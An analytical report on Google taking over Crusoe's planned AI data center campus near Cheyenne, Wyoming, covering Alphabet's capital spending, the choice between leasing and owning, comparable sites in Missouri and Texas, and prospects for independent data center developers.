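One large contract gives a rough idea of what the time is worth. In 2025 Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW of computing for a reported $300 billion over about five years, or $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, an average Google building near Cheyenne, with a 450 MW load, could bring in $6 billion a year, and opening it six months early could bring in up to $3 billion more. Google's gain would be much smaller, because most of the revenue would pay for chips and power. But even if Google kept only a tenth of the extra revenue, it would gain $300 million, so it could afford to pay a developer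 well for saving it a few months.

Crusoe's local approvals took less than six months to win, so Google could have replaced them fairly quickly, but replacing Tallgrass's turbines could have taken years. This is probably a big part of why Tallgrass stayed in the Wyoming project and Crusoe didn't.

Oracle considered the site before Google did but was skeptical of the plan to power it, according to people interviewed for *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They also said Oracle was reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond its first Abilene site. Crusoe was telling investors about Google's interest by August 2025, so Oracle was probably judging an early version of the power plan. By the time Google signed its power contracts in October 2026, AEP had bought the fuel cells and Tallgrass had an air permit.

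### Alphabet's spending and its shortage

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has roughly doubled its capital spending in each of the past two years, if it meets its plan for 2026.

| Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $52.5 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $132 billion |
| All of 2026, latest guidance | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| 2027 | No figure yet; the company expects a significant increase |

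The 2024 figure comes from Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) and the 2025 figure from measuredai. Alphabet raised its 2026 guidance to the present range in July. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the company has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter to reach that range. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, so even reaching $63 billion would take a bigger quarterly increase than any this year. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi has promised details for 2027 with the next results, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

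If Google spreads the $17 billion for the Wyoming campus evenly over the years to 2031, it will spend a little over $3 billion a year there, less than 2% of its planned spending for 2026.

Alphabet's spending guidance also suggests that Crusoe's estimate of more than $40 billion included servers and Google's $17 billion doesn't. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is for servers and 40% is for data centers and networking equipment. If Google follows the same split in Wyoming, $17 billion of buildings would go with about $25 billion of servers, for a total of about $42 billion.

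Supply, as well as money, limits how fast Alphabet can add computing. "We're still in a supply-constrained environment," Ashkenazi told analysts in July (SiliconANGLE, 2026). measuredai lists power, water and land as the main physical constraints. Google's head of energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, said in a call for investors on 12 November that demand for computing had run into limits in both the grid and the supply chain (Alphabet, 2026).

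*Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* (Jander, 2026) reports that Alphabet has been renting computing from other companies to fill the gap, even though this reduces its profits. Converge Digest describes the rented capacity as temporary, for use while Alphabet expands its own. The Wyoming site is part of the longer-term plan, since its first building won't open until 2028.

This spending has strained Alphabet's cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was negative in the second quarter and negative $9.1 billion in the third. In the third quarter it also sold $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Alphabet therefore has a reason to let someone else pay for its buildings.

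### Lease, hire or build?

Google could have leased finished buildings from Crusoe, paid Crusoe to construct buildings that Google would own, or developed the campus itself. The exact division of risk depends on the contract, but it usually looks like this:

| | Lease from a developer | Pay a developer to build | Develop it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finances construction | Developer and its lenders | Google | Google |
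| Who pays if costs rise | Mostly the developer, if the rent is fixed | Developer or Google, depending on the price terms | Google, apart from costs its contractors accept |
| Who loses from a delay | Developer loses rent; Google loses computing time | Google, less any penalty the developer pays | Google, less any penalty its contractors pay |
| Effect on Google's balance sheet | A lease liability when Google gets the building | The cost of the building as work proceeds | The cost of the building as work proceeds |

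Crusoe's first two buildings at Abilene follow the leasing model. Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the 206 MW project, according to Built In's *Crusoe Enters $3.4B Joint Venture to Build AI Data Center in Texas* (2024). The tenant's rent covers the investors' return and the developer's borrowing costs, which are generally higher than Alphabet's. If leasing raised the yearly cost of capital by two percentage points, Google would pay an extra $340 million a year on a $17 billion campus.

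Leasing postpones spending but creates a long obligation. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing shows $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started. American accounting rules keep such leases off the balance sheet until the tenant can use the property, after which they count as liabilities.

Torrence and colleagues describe another idea for the Wyoming campus, in which a neocloud backed by Google would have leased capacity there. This would have put less strain on Google's balance sheet. Google would probably have guaranteed to pay the rent if the neocloud could not, as it did in 2025 for Fluidstack, a neocloud leasing space from the Bitcoin miner TeraWulf. A guarantee costs little at first but can become very expensive if the neocloud fails.

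Alphabet already uses its credit to help other companies build. Its backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment came to $98.5 billion in the October filing. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, listed maximum payments of $5.7 billion at the end of 2025 under guarantees that helped suppliers buy equipment for future power contracts. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one covers more than power equipment.

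Google chose to own the Wyoming data centers even though its free cash flow was negative in the quarter when it filed its plan. It probably valued control more than saving cash. An owner that dislikes the schedule can change the design or replace the contractor, rather than complain to a landlord or wait until the lease lets it leave. Wanting control would also fit the concerns about cost and timetable that Bloomberg's sources described.

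Google kept the power plants out of its own construction budget, but its take-or-pay contract for the fuel cells leaves it with some of the risk.

### Google's other sites

Google had already bought a developer, Intersect, which builds data centers beside dedicated power plants. It completed the purchase on 10 March 2026 at a valuation of $5.9 billion. On the November call, Corio described Intersect as an "in-house development team" and linked the purchase to Google's need for "speed, scale, and delivery certainty". She also said Google had been considering how to gain "more direct control of our pipelines", meaning its future projects.

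Because Google owned Intersect, it already employed people who did much the same work as Crusoe by the time the two companies parted. Neither Google nor Intersect has said that Intersect is involved in Wyoming, and Intersect isn't among the partners Google named in November. But owning Intersect made Google less dependent on outside developers, which would have strengthened its position in the talks with Crusoe.

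The way Google gets power varies more from place to place than its wish to own the data centers.

| Site | Who started it | Who is developing the data centers | Main power arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | Crusoe and Tallgrass | Google | New gas-fired plants next door, with Black Hills as the seller |
| New Florence, Missouri | Google, as far as is known | Google, as far as is known | Ameren's grid, with new generation under contract |
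| Armstrong County, Texas | Crusoe | Crusoe, for Google | The regional grid, wind and on-site gas turbines |

In Missouri, Google is spending $15 billion at New Florence and also has data center sites around Kansas City. *Missouri Secures $15 Billion Investment from Google in Montgomery County*, from the Missouri Governor's Office, names the utility Ameren as a partner but no outside data center developer. Google has contracted for more than 1 GW of new generation in the state and is supporting more than 500 MW of additional capacity through Ameren. As in Wyoming, it buys power from the local utility and has promised to pay for the infrastructure it needs. However, the new plants in Missouri will serve a large existing grid, while those at Cheyenne would mainly serve one customer.

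The Texas campus is the closest comparison because Crusoe started it too. Crusoe applied for tax breaks in August 2024 with building designs that matched the Stargate project, and construction began in May 2025, according to Cleanview. Six months later, Google announced three Texas data centers, one in Armstrong County and two in Haskell County, as part of a $40 billion investment, The Texas Tribune reported.

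Crusoe first planned the Armstrong County project, called Goodnight, as a $29 billion campus with a load of 1,030 MW. It has since agreed to sell the project to Google, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. The first phase could have four buildings drawing up to 530 MW, and the whole campus could have at least six buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026). Cleanview expects the first phase to be finished in 2027 and reports that the first four buildings will use the grid, while the fifth and sixth will run entirely on gas turbines at the site.

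The fifth building covers 805,380 square feet, and the builders expected to work on it from April 2026 to May 2027, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). So Crusoe was starting a very large building for Google in Texas the same month it apparently stopped work for Google in Wyoming.

If the Texas sale has gone through, Google now owns both of the projects that Crusoe started and offered to it. Crusoe kept the construction job only in Texas. Work there had been under way for a year by June 2026, and a new developer would have needed time to take over the contracts and half-finished buildings. Nobody had started the buildings in Wyoming, so changing developers there would have been much easier for Google. Keeping a developer in the middle of a job isn't a strong endorsement, but it shows that Google's objections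 in Wyoming did not end the relationship.

### Are large companies pushing developers aside?

The Wyoming site is the best example for the claim because Google kept Crusoe's partners but not Crusoe. But one developer's exit can't show much about an industry that has attracted thousands of new developers, according to Torrence and colleagues.

Microsoft's recent behavior partly supports the claim. Reuters reported that Microsoft declined in November to expand an agreement with the neocloud Nscale in Texas and was planning to supervise some projects by Nscale, Nebius and IREN more closely. Closer supervision would give these companies less freedom, but it suggests Microsoft intends to keep using them, since it would have little reason to supervise projects it meant to abandon.

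Microsoft has also given Crusoe one of its largest jobs, the Abilene expansion that OpenAI and Oracle turned down. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will have 672 MW of computing equipment by the end of 2027. Crusoe remained the developer in Abilene when the customer changed, the reverse of what happened in Wyoming.

Carson Kearl, the Enverus analyst, made the most pessimistic forecast, telling Jean that 80% to 85% of the data center capacity under discussion could be canceled. He also said that most projects by "Crusoe-like developers" had no publicly disclosed tenants because "they don't have them, period."

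Kearl's forecast is bad news for developers, but he based it on manufacturers being unable to make enough chips by about 2030 to fill every proposed data center, not on large companies taking over sites. Many of the projects he counted may never have been likely to go ahead, since several developers can prepare sites in the hope of winning the same tenant. The Wyoming project doesn't fit the forecast well either, because it found a tenant and survived, though its developer left.

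A developer can also lose most of its proposed projects and still do well. Crusoe said in November that it had more than 6 GW under contract and over 40 GW in its pipeline. If it lost 80% to 85% of a 40 GW pipeline, it would still have 6 to 8 GW, about as much as it has under contract or slightly more.

Those contracts are the main evidence against the claim. Crusoe had 4.9 GW under contract in June, excluding Wyoming. In July it announced a 1 GW campus at Childress, Texas, for a large technology company that Crusoe (2026) did not name. That campus would account for nearly all of the increase to just over 6 GW, so the growth may come from one new customer, or one new deal with an existing customer, rather than a broad increase in business.

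On 22 October, Crusoe and the investment firm Neuberger also announced a $700 million financing facility to pay for power equipment at Crusoe's data centers. At $2 million to $3 million per megawatt, the recent price of combined-cycle plants, it would pay for roughly 230 to 350 MW of generation. This shows that at least one lender was still willing to finance Crusoe after the Wyoming exit, though the sum is small beside the funding round of more than $10 billion it was seeking in June. Crusoe also still has to deliver the buildings it has contracted to provide, and customers were reportedly worried about delivery.

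Crusoe has one of the same weaknesses at Childress as in Wyoming, because another company, Lancium, owns the 270 acres and will develop and manage the energy infrastructure, as it does at Abilene. A customer unhappy with Crusoe could in principle keep Lancium and find another builder. The important difference is that Crusoe counts its contracts at Childress and Abilene as signed, while in Wyoming it had only exclusive talks.

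Large companies still need developers to find sites and build on them, especially while they are short of capacity. The developers most at risk are those without a signed tenant or control of something scarce, such as land with a power connection or a place in the queue for turbines. Crusoe had neither in Wyoming. If more customers want to own their data centers, even successful developers may have to accept a smaller role, earning a fee for construction instead of rent that can last for decades.

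Google is also giving up some of the secrecy that developers have provided. Corio said Google no longer uses confidentiality agreements with state and local governments and will disclose its involvement at the first application or public meeting, whichever comes first. Once Google had chosen a site, a developer would find it harder to keep Google's name out of county hearings, as Crusoe did in Wyoming. A developer could still seek permits before looking for a tenant.

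### Who would use the computing?

Google has not said what it will run in Wyoming. It could use the campus to train and run its Gemini models, support Search and YouTube, or serve cloud customers. It could also do all of these, since it can move work between data centers as demand changes.

Google's cloud business makes it likely that outside customers will use some of the site. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In July it had a backlog of $514 billion in work that customers had contracted for but not yet received. Converge Digest reported that just over half of this would become revenue within two years. That leaves almost $250 billion for the period after mid-2028, when the Wyoming buildings are due to open. Google will need capacity somewhere for that work, but no published contract ties any of it to Cheyenne.

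AI companies are plausible customers for the campus. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips. Much of that capacity was due in 2026, too early for Wyoming, and neither company has linked the agreement to the campus. Alphabet's October filing also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. There is no published link between that contract and Wyoming either, so naming Anthropic or Crux AI as a future user would be speculation.

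The discarded plan for a Google-backed neocloud is slightly better evidence of who would use the computing capacity, because it concerned this site. Neoclouds rent out computing, so some people in the talks may have expected outside customers. But Google could equally have rented the capacity itself, and in either case it no longer needed the neocloud once it decided to own the buildings.
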